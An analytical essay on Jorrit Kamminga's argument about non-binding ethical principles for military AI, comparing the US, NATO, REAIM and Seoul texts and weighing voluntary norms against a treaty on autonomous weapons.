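# Jorrit Kamminga on Non-Binding Rules for Military AI

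## Kamminga and the documents in question

Jorrit Kamminga is a Dutch political scientist who writes about the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) in defence. He has a doctorate in international relations, and much of his earlier work was about Afghanistan. For the aid organisation Oxfam, he wrote about Afghans returning to their country and, in *Between a feminist and operational approach to Afghan women in the police*, about policewomen. Until 2023 he was an associate fellow of the Clingendael Institute, a Dutch think tank on international affairs. In 2021 he joined RAIN, a research and consulting firm, and by 2022 he was director of its ethics division. RAIN works in the defence AI market, so Kamminga is part of the market whose ethics he writes about.

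In *More Than a Bicycle Brake on a Missile*, an article for the American security website War on the Rocks, Kamminga (2022) wrote that states tended to respond to military AI by adopting ethical principles that no authority enforces, rather than new treaties. His examples were the principles of the US Department of Defense (February 2020), NATO (October 2021) and the United Kingdom (June 2022). Three international texts have followed: the Call to Action from a 2023 summit in The Hague, a Political Declaration that the United States launched at the same summit, and the Blueprint for Action from a 2024 summit in Seoul. All three postdate the article, so anything his argument implies for them is an inference from what he said about the American and allied principles.

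### What makes a text non-binding

A treaty creates legal duties for the states that join it. A state that breaks a treaty violates international law, and the injured parties can demand that it stop and repair the damage, sometimes in court. States endorse a non-binding instrument politically, but it creates no legal duties and has no enforcement body. A government that ignores one risks embarrassment and awkward questions from allies or its own parliament, but not a legal claim.

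Whether a text is legally binding depends on what the parties intend, and a solemn title does not make it so. Under US federal rules (published online as the eCFR), a text counts as an international agreement only if the parties mean it to be legally binding and governed by international law. The rules give the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a accord of great political weight between the Cold War blocs, as an example of a text that falls outside this definition. Governments use such texts constantly. In *Non-Legally Binding Exchanges and Instruments*, a submission to the UN's International Law Commission, the US government named flexibility as a principal benefit. The Commission is still working out general rules for these texts. In *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, Fife (2026) reported in June that the Commission's drafting committee had provisionally adopted five draft conclusions.

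Legal force and enforcement are different things, though people often confuse them. Many treaties have no body to enforce them, while a defence ministry can order its own staff to follow a policy that isn't law.

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, is binding whether or not anyone uses AI. It obliges the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants, to refrain from attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, and to take precautions. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, note that its fundamental principles bind every state as customary law. Steene, a Pentagon adviser, helped to develop the Declaration, and they stress that it neither adds to those duties nor alters them. A state therefore has the same duties under humanitarian law whether or not it endorses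 a set of AI principles, and endorsing one does not fulfil them. Most of what the principles add concerns the time before an attack, when people design, test and buy a system and train its users.

Much of the quarrel over binding rules is about autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. A drone that circles over an area and dives on whatever its sensors match to the profile of a tank is an autonomous weapon, but a drone that a pilot steers onto a tank is not. This is a working definition. Diplomats have discussed such weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN arms treaty, but had not agreed on an official definition by 2023, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), an account published for the American Society of International Law.

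Many participants in that debate want meaningful human control, which means that people should keep enough understanding of a weapon, and enough influence over it, to answer for its use. The word "meaningful" is hard to define. An operator who has three seconds to approve a target picked by a computer is formally in control, but few people would call that control meaningful. Kamminga nonetheless cited the principle as common ground in an otherwise divided debate. None of the five documents below uses the phrase "meaningful human control" or forbids any type of weapon.

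### American and allied principles, 2020 and 2021

The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, spent 15 months on the American principles and consulted AI experts, current and former defence leaders and the public. The department adopted them in February 2020. They cover both combat and non-combat uses, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*. Each of the five principles is an adjective with a one-sentence explanation.

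- *Responsible*: personnel use judgement and care, and remain responsible for the AI they develop and use.
- *Equitable*: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias. This is narrower than the adjective suggests.
- *Traceable*: the relevant staff understand the technology, and its methods, data sources and documentation are open to audit.
- *Reliable*: each system has well-defined uses, and the department tests it within those uses for as long as it is in service.
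- *Governable*: people can disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

The five sentences contain nothing about weapons, the use of force or the law. This omission matters less because separate Pentagon directives already covered the law of war and autonomy in weapons. The text also names nobody to check compliance. It is one department's policy, not an international instrument, and the department can turn it into instructions for its own people. The department issued an implementing memorandum in 2021 and a longer implementation plan in June 2022.

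NATO's defence ministers adopted their version in October 2021 as part of the alliance's first AI strategy. Only a summary of the strategy is public, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute noted at the time. It lists lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. These principles clearly draw on the Pentagon's, repeating whole phrases about "explicit, well-defined" uses. The main addition is lawfulness, under which allies commit to developing and using AI in accordance with national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law. Explainability is also new as a heading, although the American text already required staff to understand their systems.

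The six principles apply to every type of AI application and serve as a baseline for allies, some of which already had national principles. They do not change existing obligations. They are part of a strategy that is also meant, among other things, to "accelerate and mainstream AI adoption". Verification can happen at NATO level, national level or both, so an ally can in effect check itself. NATO (2022) later set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to help put the principles into practice, and described it as a forum for allies.

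### Two texts from The Hague, 2023

The Dutch ministries of foreign affairs and defence co-hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) with South Korea on 15 and 16 February 2023. RSIS (2025), a Singapore school of international studies, explains that the organisers wanted a wider conversation than the one on autonomous weapons. Some accounts confuse two documents from those days. The participants agreed on the Call to Action, which the Government of the Netherlands announced as the summit's result. The US State Department also unveiled its own text, the Political Declaration, at the summit.

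The Call to Action published by REAIM (2023) covers military AI in general, and its 25 points address companies, universities and think tanks as well as governments. Most of its verbs are mild, such as "acknowledge", "recognise", "note", "welcome" and "invite". The endorsers concede that they "do not and cannot fully comprehend" what the technology will bring. They warn that a state that adopts AI too late may end up at a military disadvantage, while one that adopts it too early, without enough testing, may cause inadvertent harm. Several points concern data governance, the training of personnel and the exchange of lessons. In point 19, the most concrete request, the endorsers invite states to write national frameworks, strategies and principles.

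The Call does not use the word "weapon" or mention nuclear arms. It refers to international law only in general and does not name humanitarian law. RSIS called the text very broadly framed and focused on further dialogue, which seems fair.

The American text, *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), by the U.S. Department of State, is only for states and is far more specific. The first version, reproduced by the trade magazine Inside Unmanned Systems in *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, consisted of an introduction and twelve statements of what states should do. Much of it is the Pentagon's five principles rewritten for other governments. It also called for legal reviews, senior officials' oversight of "high-consequence applications", and human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.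 According to Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, no other country publicly signed up at first.

So the United States negotiated, and in November 2023 it released a revised text with ten measures and a closing list of commitments. Dozens of states have endorsed the text. The revision made some passages firmer. A state's methods and data sources now have to be transparent to its defence personnel as well as auditable, and training has to address automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's recommendation without thinking. Endorsers should also consider how AI could improve the protection of civilians. The revision also weakened some passages and dropped others, including a sentence about applying the practices to exports of military AI. The nuclear clause was dropped because, as Depp reports, many of the signatories feared that agreeing to constrain nuclear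 weapons would legitimise them.

Depp also writes that the revision abandoned the promise to keep discussing the practices and promoting them to others, but a comparison of the two texts shows that the drafters moved it to the closing list.

According to the commentary by Steene and Jenks, "military AI capabilities" in the revised Declaration include software for payroll, recruitment and promotions as well as weapons and battlefield decision aids. They explain that the Declaration refers to "unintended bias" because some bias is deliberate. An army may, for example, build a preference for candidates with language skills into its promotion software. They also make clear that a state's own defence staff must be able to audit a system, but people outside the defence establishment need not be able to. Endorsers promise to release "appropriate information" about what they have done, but the Declaration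 doesn't specify a format, deadline or audience.

### The Seoul Blueprint, 2024

The second REAIM summit, held in Seoul in September 2024, endorsed the Blueprint for Action as its outcome document, according to South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Lee's Reuters report, *South Korea summit announces 'blueprint' for using AI in the military*, described it as more practical than the Call to Action but still legally non-binding.

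The REAIM (2024) text has 20 points, which cover the effects of AI on peace and security, responsible use, and future governance. Unlike the Call, it refers to humanitarian law and to weapons. It singles out certain applications for particular attention, including AI-enabled weapons, decision-support systems for combat, and cyber operations. It also warns of arms races and a lower threshold for conflict.

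The Blueprint also restored the nuclear clause. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, traces the idea to a 2022 working paper in which France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised to keep "human control and involvement" in every action critical to a decision on nuclear use. The same wording appeared in the American declaration of February 2023 but was gone by November. The version agreed in Seoul added "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons", which seems to answer the objection that had led to the clause's removal a year earlier.

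The Blueprint promises less on practical measures than a quick reading suggests. In point 10, the endorsers commit only to further discussion of measures such as testing protocols, national oversight, continuous monitoring and accountability frameworks. Point 11 merely encourages legal reviews. The Blueprint has no counterpart to the Declaration's requirement that people be able to deactivate a misbehaving system. Point 12 adds that work on responsible AI should not hamper research and innovation.

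### How the wording on human responsibility changed

All of these texts contain some version of the idea that people must answer for what military AI does, but the wording is different each time.

| Document | Wording |
|---|---|
| U.S. Department of Defense, 2020 | Personnel "will exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care while remaining responsible" |
| NATO, 2021 | "clear human responsibility shall apply in order to ensure accountability" |
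| REAIM Call to Action, 2023 | "we will work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions" |
| Political Declaration, February 2023, text in Inside Unmanned Systems | Personnel exercise "appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgment" |
| Political Declaration, November 2023, text in Steene and Jenks | Personnel "exercise appropriate care" |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, 2024 | "responsibility and accountability can never be transferred to machines" |

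The American principle of 2020 applies to the department's own personnel, whom it can identify, train and discipline. NATO's sentence doesn't mention any people. The Call to Action assigns responsibility to "humans" in general, and its endorsers promise an effort ("work to ensure"), whereas the Pentagon had described a duty. The second version of the Political Declaration omits the words on human judgement from the sentence on care, a change that neither Depp nor Steene and Jenks mention. But the introduction still refers to a responsible human chain of command, and another paragraph still requires training so that users can make "context-informed judgments".

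The firmest of the six sentences is in the Blueprint, but it concerns responsibility, not control, and a commander can be answerable for a strike that she had no real chance to stop. A separate line in the REAIM text comes closer to meaningful human control, and it is the only passage in the five documents that ties human control to the use of force in general. In it, the endorsers call for "appropriate human involvement", with measures on "human judgement and control over the use of force". Each state decides what counts as appropriate. The Pathways to Action, which REAIM (2026) published after a third summit in A Coruña, list factors to consider, such as the operational context and the training and fatigue of the people involved, but set no minimum.

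## Kamminga's view: principles matter only if they are put into practice

Kamminga began his 2022 article with how armed forces buy technology. Over the previous decade, the American military had adopted Silicon Valley's habits. It wanted to buy software from startups, test early prototypes and update the software constantly, with standard interfaces for plugging in new components. He saw a growing conflict between the speed of this approach and what he called "ethical due care", the moral scrutiny that a military AI system should receive before and during use. That scrutiny goes beyond safety and reliability to fairness, transparency and the risk of unintended or disproportionate harm.

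He gave no worked example of the conflict, but suppose a supplier releases a new version of its target-recognition software every two weeks, and a careful review takes two months. By the time the reviewers finish, the version they reviewed is four releases old. The army can hold back the updates, which may lead to deaths if the enemy has changed its camouflage, or it can give soldiers software that nobody has reviewed.

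### Competition as the cause

Kamminga blamed military competition for the imbalance. He wrote that AI ethics was "little more than a by-product" of the fear that rivals of almost equal strength would pull ahead and win a war. He called the result a self-fulfilling prophecy. A state that expects its rivals to fight with AI hurries to build its own, which gives the rivals the same reason to hurry.

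Kamminga's evidence comes mostly from what governments and their advisers wrote. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US government, warned that China might gain a decisive lead in military AI. Kamminga pointed out that its core recommendation was to do better against that threat, rather than to get US ethical checks in order first. He quoted official statements that America "must win the AI competition" and that Britain must adopt AI "at pace and scale". He also found no ethics in the military's visions of future war, such as "hyperwar" and "mosaic warfare", or in Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's project to connect the sensors and weapons of all its services. These examples show what governments cared about most, but he cited no case in which anyone skipped a review or fielded an unsafe system because of a rival.

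Two months before Kamminga criticised governments for such rhetoric, his own employer used much the same language. In a July 2022 press release that listed Kamminga as the contact, RAIN Research Group (2022) argued that the United States "must adapt to incorporate emerging technology more quickly and effectively" to remain competitive. The release advertised, among other things, a directory of venture capital firms in the defence sector.

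Competition also helps explain why states preferred principles to treaties. Kamminga wrote that about 30 countries wanted a pre-emptive ban on lethal autonomous weapons, but there was no prospect of a credible text. The biggest military powers wanted guidelines, more research or no change, so development continued "virtually unhindered by an ethical debate".

### Four roles for principles that nobody enforces

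Kamminga did not dismiss the principles that states adopted instead. He described four roles they could play, and his account allows one set of principles to play several of them.

Non-binding principles could be a stopgap until legislators pass binding rules. The Pentagon's principles might one day become laws and regulations, which Kamminga thought would partly resolve the conflict between speed and care. But legislation takes a long time, somebody then has to implement and enforce it, and he saw no political or bureaucratic will to begin. Still, he presumably expected some rules eventually, since he told RAIN Research Group that his division helped clients to "prepare for the impact of new regulation".

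Principles could also take the place of regulation, as a form of self-regulation. *Taming the Killer Robot*, a paper from the US Air Force's Air University, describes the Pentagon's list the same way. Kamminga added that principles might even amount to a call for deregulation. He didn't elaborate, but the reasoning is familiar from other industries, where an organisation that has promised to behave well can argue that it doesn't need a law.

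Kamminga granted that one could judge the Pentagon's principles to be ethics-washing, which means publishing ethical principles to look responsible without changing conduct. He replied by pointing to their "performativity", the idea that making a public statement is itself an act with consequences. By publishing the principles, the Pentagon told everyone that it took ethics seriously. In his view, this "arguably now forces" it to report on progress and to answer for any discrepancy between its principles, policies and practice.

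"Arguably" is the right word, because the principles give nobody the power to demand such a report. The pressure has to come from members of Congress, journalists, allies or the department's own staff, who can cite the principles but need to know how a system behaves and how the department tested it. Yet Kamminga complained in the same article that progress on AI ethics in defence was "mostly inward-looking" and lacked transparency. He also described unequal access to information as inherent in the sector, from the military chain of command to what governments tell parliaments and citizens. So his reply to the charge works only where outsiders can see the discrepancies, and by his own account they often can't. A published principle still helps a little, because it gives a critic who obtains a bad test report a standard to compare it with.

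The principles would set a stronger example for other countries as they spread through NATO. Kamminga argued that countries outside the alliance may have to take ethics seriously, whether or not they care about it, if they depend on weapons or dual-use technology (civilian technology with military uses) from countries that have such principles. That seems plausible for a small country with one main supplier, but the argument applies much less to China or Russia, which have large arms industries of their own.

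He expected critics to ask what the moral high ground is worth "if Russian tanks are at your doorstep". He answered that governments need to make a convincing public case that AI ethics reflects a nation's core values and matters regardless of what China or Russia might do. This is a claim about what governments should believe, and a country with tanks at its border may well agree with it and still want the software urgently.

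The remaining role is to put pressure on suppliers. A defence ministry can do this without a new law or other countries changing their position, because it is a large customer and can refuse to buy.

### Explainability, from principle to contract

NATO lists explainability among its principles, and the Pentagon asks its staff to understand the technology they use. Both are difficult to put into practice because much of modern AI is a "black box". A neural network reaches its result through calculations with a vast number of learned values, and even its developers often can't say why it labelled one vehicle a tank and another a tractor.

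To put the principle into practice, a ministry first has to make demands on companies. Kamminga thought that the Pentagon might have to be strict with commercial suppliers, and he mentioned AI and Data Acceleration, a programme for bringing AI into its military commands. He also saw a business opportunity for companies such as CalypsoAI, Fiddler AI, Robust Intelligence and TruEra, which sold products that the Pentagon could plug into its systems to make the systems' decisions less opaque.

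The next step would be to make explainability a legal requirement for buying, developing or using a system. He thought the process stalls here because "the very concept of explainable AI is still under development". A contract needs a test that a product can pass or fail. If it says only that the software must be "explainable", each supplier will choose the meaning that is easiest to satisfy. For example, if an army wants software to find tanks in drone footage, one supplier's tool might highlight the part of the picture that most influenced the result. Another's might produce a sentence, such as "tracked vehicle with a long gun barrel", which may or may not match what the software computed. A developer looking for faults, an operator with ten seconds to decide and an investigator examining a mistaken strike also need different things from an explanation.

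Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo (2024), in *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence*, found a related gap in the guidance that defence organisations publish. Its writers went from principles to instructions without first working out the ethical requirements that the instructions have to meet. For the tank software, working out those requirements would mean deciding who needs an explanation and what they will use it for.

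The technical difficulty has persisted since the article was published. Chateigner (2026) wrote in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Military Operations* in September that the internal logic of the deep learning systems behind military decisions still "resists inspection".

A good definition would not settle the matter either. Kamminga warned that explainability alone might never guarantee ethical AI, because armies use these systems on complex and unpredictable battlefields. A system could give an accurate explanation, such as that it recommended striking a building because of a radio signal, and the strike could still kill the family next door. Explanations may also make people trust a machine more than they should. *Etica del uso de la IA en operaciones en el dominio cognitivo* (2026), from ACAMI, a Spanish academy of military studies, calls users' overconfidence in AI output a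 very serious problem.

Kamminga nevertheless saw great potential in tools that check systems for bias, mistakes and hostile manipulation, "especially if they were to become mandatory". Some of these checks are easier to write into a contract than a requirement for explanations, because an army can measure error rates without first agreeing on what an explanation is. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, makes a similar case for certification before the government awards a contract. It treats opacity as a design problem that operators can't fix later. Certification would establish where a system can be trusted and when it is most likely to fail, even if nobody can explain its individual decisions.

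### What would give the principles weight

Kamminga wrote that without implementation, ethical standards "don't leave the realm of philosophical arguments". He wanted arrangements that affect how people research, design, develop and use a system. The best effort he knew of came from the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology. Its November 2021 guidelines ask staff to apply the principles throughout a system's life and to check that each project complies with them. He was unsure whether even these guidelines could close the gap between speed and care.

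He also overstated his case when he claimed that there had been no public statements about implementing the Pentagon's principles. The department had issued its implementation plan three months before the article, and while that plan was still being prepared, Stanley-Lockman's *Responsible and Ethical Military AI* had described a shift towards putting the principles into practice. The plan does not settle his larger doubt, since it might not be carried out either.

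Kamminga also had doubts about motives. The British defence AI strategy of June 2022 promised that the country's approach to AI ethics "will enable – rather than constrain" the adoption of AI. Kamminga argues that such statements immediately weaken the normative power of ethics, meaning its power to limit what people may do. He has a point, although the promise can be read more mildly, since soldiers are unlikely to use software they distrust and careful testing can therefore speed up adoption. But if a test shows that the army should abandon a useful system, a ministry that has promised not to constrain adoption has given itself a reason to ignore the result.

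Allies would also have to agree on what their terms mean and how to apply them. Kamminga called for more money for this work and for more sharing of research and experience. He also wanted countries outside NATO to join the cooperation, but admitted that divisions over autonomous weapons would make this hard.

His other condition was that governments value ethics for its own sake and stop treating it as a by-product of military calculations. Yet he supported this by appealing to their interests, arguing that a country that takes ethics seriously gains soft power, the ability to attract and persuade others, which matters in the wider competition. He called these gains "spill-over effects", so he probably meant them as a bonus. But a government that adopts ethics to gain influence has reason to drop it when the influence fades.

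### The bicycle brake and human choice

None of these measures would remove what Kamminga considered the biggest obstacle, the conflicting geopolitical and military interests of states. He saw no "silver bullet" in either international legislation or ethical regulation. In June 2022, in another press release from RAIN Research Group (2022), he had said that AI "mandates a re-examination of the ethics of war". But the article concedes that AI ethics within the defence sector will always be a partial solution, and that it won't settle when it is ethical to go to war.

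The image in the title comes from Ulrich Beck, a German sociologist known for his work on technological risk. Kamminga concluded that AI ethics will remain the bicycle brakes on a hypersonic missile as long as countries think only about military competition. Beck's version used an intercontinental aircraft instead of a missile, and Orange Pill Wiki's *Ulrich Beck (1944–2015)* applies it to the safety rules that failed to prevent the Chernobyl disaster. A brake that can stop a bicycle makes no difference on a missile that flies at more than five times the speed of sound. If the comparison is right, better wording won't make the principles effective while the competition behind the technology stays the same.

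According to Kamminga, "the only hope" of slowing the missile lies in human beings. People can build ethical principles into AI systems from the start, but this "only gets us halfway", so they also have to decide where to draw the line on AI in defence. This looks inconsistent with his claim that, in the present political mindset, there is "simply nothing that AI ethics can do" to keep pace. If competition crowds out ethics, it should also crowd out the human choice to be ethical.

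The two claims are compatible if the mindset is itself a choice. His conclusion is conditional ("as long as countries only focus on the need to compete militarily"), and the remark about a self-fulfilling prophecy suggests that people sustain the race partly by believing in it. He was less careful elsewhere, writing unconditionally that conflicting interests "will continue to prevent" states from dealing with AI ethics in defence.

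A larger difficulty is that no state makes the choice alone. Two rival governments may both sincerely value ethics and prefer to test their systems slowly, but still race because each fears being the only one to slow down. A change of attitude in one government doesn't remove that fear, because each side needs some assurance about the other. Arms control treaties with inspections are meant to provide it, though inspecting software is much harder than counting missiles. Kamminga offered no substitute for such assurance. He also didn't specify who should make the choice, though engineers, generals and voters can influence it in very different ways.

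Kamminga's faith in people is most convincing where care also makes a system work better. No commander wants software that mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier, so testing for errors has military value, as he noted. Competition may shorten the tests, but it doesn't make them pointless. A weapon that works well but is unethical is a harder case, because his argument then depends entirely on someone's willingness to give up an advantage.

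### The commentary on Ukraine

In March 2023 Kamminga returned to the subject of speed in *Ukraine: A Living Lab for AI Warfare*, a commentary for National Defense Magazine written with Robin Fontes, a retired American major general and former deputy commander at Army Cyber Command. OODA Loop's *Ukraine is a Master Class in Cyber Defense* reproduces much of the text. Fontes and Kamminga wrote that a drone war "is not immediately an AI war" and that AI had not yet changed the character of warfare. In Ukraine, it was most widely used to analyse satellite images and other geographic data. But they considered the war an unprecedented testing ground, where companies and governments could keep adapting their systems for immediate use.

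The 2022 article described speed as a matter of procurement culture and official rhetoric, and the commentary adds a concrete example. The American company Primer used its AI tools to analyse unencrypted Russian radio traffic, and the systems needed constant retraining to cope with, for example, slang names for weapons. OODA Loop relays the argument that AI-enabled weapons differ from conventional ones because the data they gather in use can directly improve them. This makes ethical due care harder than it is for a rifle. Such a system may soon behave differently from the version a reviewer approved before its first use, so the review has to continue for as long as the retraining does.

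Private companies also play a larger part in the war in Ukraine than in the article. Palantir provided software for following troop movements and assessing damage, and in March 2022 Ukraine's defence ministry began using Clearview AI's facial recognition for purposes that included identifying dead soldiers. The Pentagon can put ethical conditions into its contracts, but those conditions don't automatically cover what an American company supplies to another government. Pressure on suppliers, the most practical of the four roles, is therefore incomplete in the kind of war where companies learn fastest.

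Fontes and Kamminga ended with what they called a "tragic paradox". Each day that people die in the war in Ukraine, AI systems learn from real battlefield data "to become more effective in fighting the next one". In the passages in OODA Loop, they mention ethical and legal concerns about loitering munitions, drones that circle until they find a target, but propose no rules or principles. They also describe an AI revolution in warfare that "will not stop", which leaves people to decide how armies use AI, with little say in whether they use it.

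### Applying his criteria to the later texts

Kamminga seems to have published nothing about the REAIM summits or the Political Declaration. He was still working in the sector in April 2026, when a press release from the consultancy Nicholson MacDonald Group (2026) listed him as the contact for RAINCLOUD Group, whose business network for the defence industry has more than 6,600 members.

Judging by the 2022 article, he would probably welcome the role that countries outside NATO, such as South Korea, have played in the summits. According to HCSS's *GC REAIM at the REAIM 2026 Summit* (2026), the central question of the 2026 summit was also his main concern, how to translate principles into operational practice, although there is no sign that the organisers took the question from him. He would be less pleased that the Call to Action invites states to write more principles. The Seoul Blueprint's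 line that responsible AI should not hamper innovation resembles the British sentence he objected to.

The Political Declaration fits his criteria better, because its measures on testing and training are specific enough for a ministry to carry out. By those criteria, its weakness is the promise to release only "appropriate information". His answer to ethics-washing depends on outsiders being able to compare what governments say with what they do, but the Declaration lets each government decide how much to disclose.

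## The case for voluntary norms and the case for a treaty

On 20 February 2023, four days after the first REAIM summit ended, Hammelburg, a Dutch member of parliament for the liberal party D66, asked the government why the participating countries had not committed to a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Hammelburg also wanted strong regulation of AI in the defence industry. The ministers of foreign affairs and defence replied in April. Their answer, in the lower house record *Vragen van het lid Hammelburg (D66) aan de Ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken* (Tweede Kamer, 2023), contains the main argument for voluntary norms.

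### Why the Dutch hosts did not seek a ban

The ministers wrote that they had chosen a broad and inclusive approach. They wanted the summit to move military AI up the political agenda and to improve understanding of it, which would in time contribute to stronger regulation. Eighty national delegations came, and almost 60 states joined the Call to Action, including the United States and China, which the ministers described as the most important investors.

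Alongside the Call, the government still wanted an explicit ban on autonomous weapons that no army could use lawfully, and regulation of the rest. It pursued both the ban and the regulation under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), because all the great military powers belong to it. The ministers saw little support for negotiating anywhere else, and doubted that a treaty without those powers would be effective. Even within the CCW, states had not agreed on how to define terms such as full and partial autonomy, or on whether a ban was necessary. Governments can discuss such questions at a summit without first agreeing to be bound by the answers.

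The ministers supported a narrower ban than the one Hammelburg asked about. Humanitarian law already prohibits weapons whose effects an army cannot limit as the law requires, so banning weapons that cannot be used lawfully would add little unless the ban named particular designs or uses. The ministers also called weapons with autonomous features indispensable to a technologically advanced army, so the Netherlands had an interest in keeping many of them legal. That interest helps explain the country's patience, though it doesn't make its argument wrong.

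### How a voluntary norm might grow into law

In *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, Sweijs and Romansky (2024) use a model from the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink to explain how a text without legal force could come to influence governments. In this model, a few promoters propose a norm and its wording. If enough important states accept it, others become more inclined to follow, and the norm spreads in a cascade. Eventually it becomes part of how governments see their own values and interests. For example, a few armies might promise to fit their AI systems with an off switch, their allies might copy the promise, and after some years no procurement officer would consider a system without one. States can write the norm into law at any point in this process, but they may never do so.

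Sweijs and Romansky argue that laying foundations early has historically made later agreement easier. Their precedents range from medieval limits on the crossbow to the bans on chemical weapons, landmines and cluster munitions. Many of the modern examples were treaties from the start, so they support the argument less than they appear to. Two that were not, the Missile Technology Control Regime of 1987 and the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, are still voluntary. However, their members apply them through national export laws, which bind companies. A voluntary norm can therefore gain legal force within countries without becoming a treaty.

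The same study examines 13 international initiatives on AI, seven of them military, and assesses how readily states would adopt each group of principles and whether anyone could verify or enforce compliance. States readily accept that military AI must comply with international law and that humans remain responsible for it. Both principles are hard to verify and enforce because nobody has agreed on what counts as a violation. Governability, the principle behind the off switch, is easier to verify, but Sweijs and Romansky consider it less likely to win agreement. Wide support for a principle may therefore reflect only the difficulty of checking compliance.

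They also acknowledge that states can abuse norms. Some states engage in "norm signalling", adhering to a norm for show to gain a better reputation or a seat in certain discussions. Others interpret the norm so broadly that it permits what they were already doing. The proposed remedy is to move from general concepts to technical and operational standards.

### The Global Commission's mixture of voluntary and binding rules

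The Dutch foreign ministry launched the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM) at the 2023 summit. Its members include computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers. In GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025), they argue that developers and armies should build legal and ethical compliance into a system from the earliest stage and maintain it until the system's retirement. The report has five core recommendations:

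- Base military AI on ethical principles and the international law that already applies.
- Agree "at a legally binding level" that humans keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.
- Adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility, with training and rigorous testing.
- Set up a permanent dialogue among states, industry and civil society, perhaps starting from a yearly REAIM meeting.
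- Create a network of experts to help states that lack the knowledge to do all this.

The nuclear recommendation is less firm than it sounds, because the commissioners say states could pursue it through either national policy declarations or an international agreement. A policy declaration doesn't normally bind other states or prevent a later government from changing its mind. Elsewhere, the commissioners propose a legally binding agreement to prevent incidents with military AI. For military AI in general, they leave open whether states should move towards a framework convention (a treaty that sets out general duties and leaves the details for later) or a non-binding framework with a mechanism for putting it into practice.

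So the commission belongs only partly to the voluntary camp. It also does not independently confirm what the Dutch ministers and Sweijs and Romansky argued, because Sweijs was its scientific adviser, Romansky drafted its report as "penholder", and their think tank served as its secretariat.

Kamminga shares much of this thinking, including the idea that principles might prepare the way for regulation. But the Dutch case depends on turning principles into law, which he saw no will to do. He also wanted NATO's members to agree among themselves first and then widen the circle of like-minded nations, whereas the Dutch hosts wanted China's support from the beginning. The Dutch approach wins more endorsements, but the text has to suit governments that agree on very little, which probably explains why the Call to Action contains so few concrete promises.

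### The case for a treaty

Supporters of a treaty include governments, humanitarian organisations and campaigners. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that includes the Dutch peace organisation PAX, has campaigned for a treaty for more than a decade. In February 2023, a week after the summit in The Hague, 33 Latin American and Caribbean states met in Costa Rica and declared an "urgent need to negotiate a legally binding instrument" on autonomy in weapons. That October, the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) jointly called for new prohibitions and restrictions. The ICRC, which promotes and helps to develop humanitarian law, says states urgently need new rules to clarify how that law applies to autonomous weapons.

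The ICRC has also proposed predictability as a standard for separating acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones. If the soldier who launches a drone can't foresee what kinds of object it will attack, she can't judge whether the attack is lawful. Liivoja (2025), in *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law*, points out that none of the major sets of principles lists predictability, although diplomats at the CCW often discuss it. The closest principle they include is reliability, but a weapon may reliably hit the targets its software selects even if its user can't foresee what those targets will be.

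The fullest argument against relying on voluntary texts is in *‘Responsible AI’ in the Military Domain*, which grew out of a panel at the 2023 summit and was posted on the international law blog Opinio Juris. It argues that because nobody has defined "responsible AI", each state can decide what counts as responsible and then declare that its own conduct qualifies. A government that doesn't want legal limits can cite the declaration as proof that it is doing something. The post also describes officials at the summit who presented their own countries' military AI as responsible and their rivals' as irresponsible. That view makes a common rule look like a concession to the enemy and national codes of conduct look sufficient.

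Delay also means that military practices can become normal before diplomats have agreed on whether to allow them. Armed forces are already changing how people and machines share decisions, in some cases leaving operators less opportunity to reflect. Companies do not necessarily oppose rules. Petter Bedoire, the chief technology officer of the Swedish arms manufacturer Saab, told the summit that governments should give more guidance because humanitarian law "is not precise enough".

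The Dutch ministers' doubt about a treaty without the great powers is the hardest objection to answer. Opinio Juris replies that regions can start the process and fix some principles in law even if the major developers do not sign at once. The 1997 landmine ban partly supports this. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but more than 160 states did, and most of those with stockpiles destroyed them. In 2025, however, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave because of the threat from Russia. Kamminga's question about the value of the moral high ground with Russian tanks at the door therefore applies to treaties as well as to ethical principles. Still, a state has to give formal notice before it leaves a treaty, which it does not have to do to stop following a declaration.

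A treaty on autonomous weapons would also leave out much of what the voluntary texts cover. Sweijs and Romansky mention "Lavender", an AI tool that Israel has used in Gaza, and say it is unresolved how far the tool influenced or even determined the choice of targets. If an officer approves each target that such software suggests, the weapon that strikes it isn't autonomous, even if the officer gives the approval little thought. GC REAIM warns that commanders may follow such suggestions without checking whether an attack is legal. The Seoul Blueprint singles out these decision-support systems, which a treaty limited to autonomous weapons would probably not cover. This is a good reason to have other rules in addition to a weapons treaty, but it doesn't justify going without the treaty.

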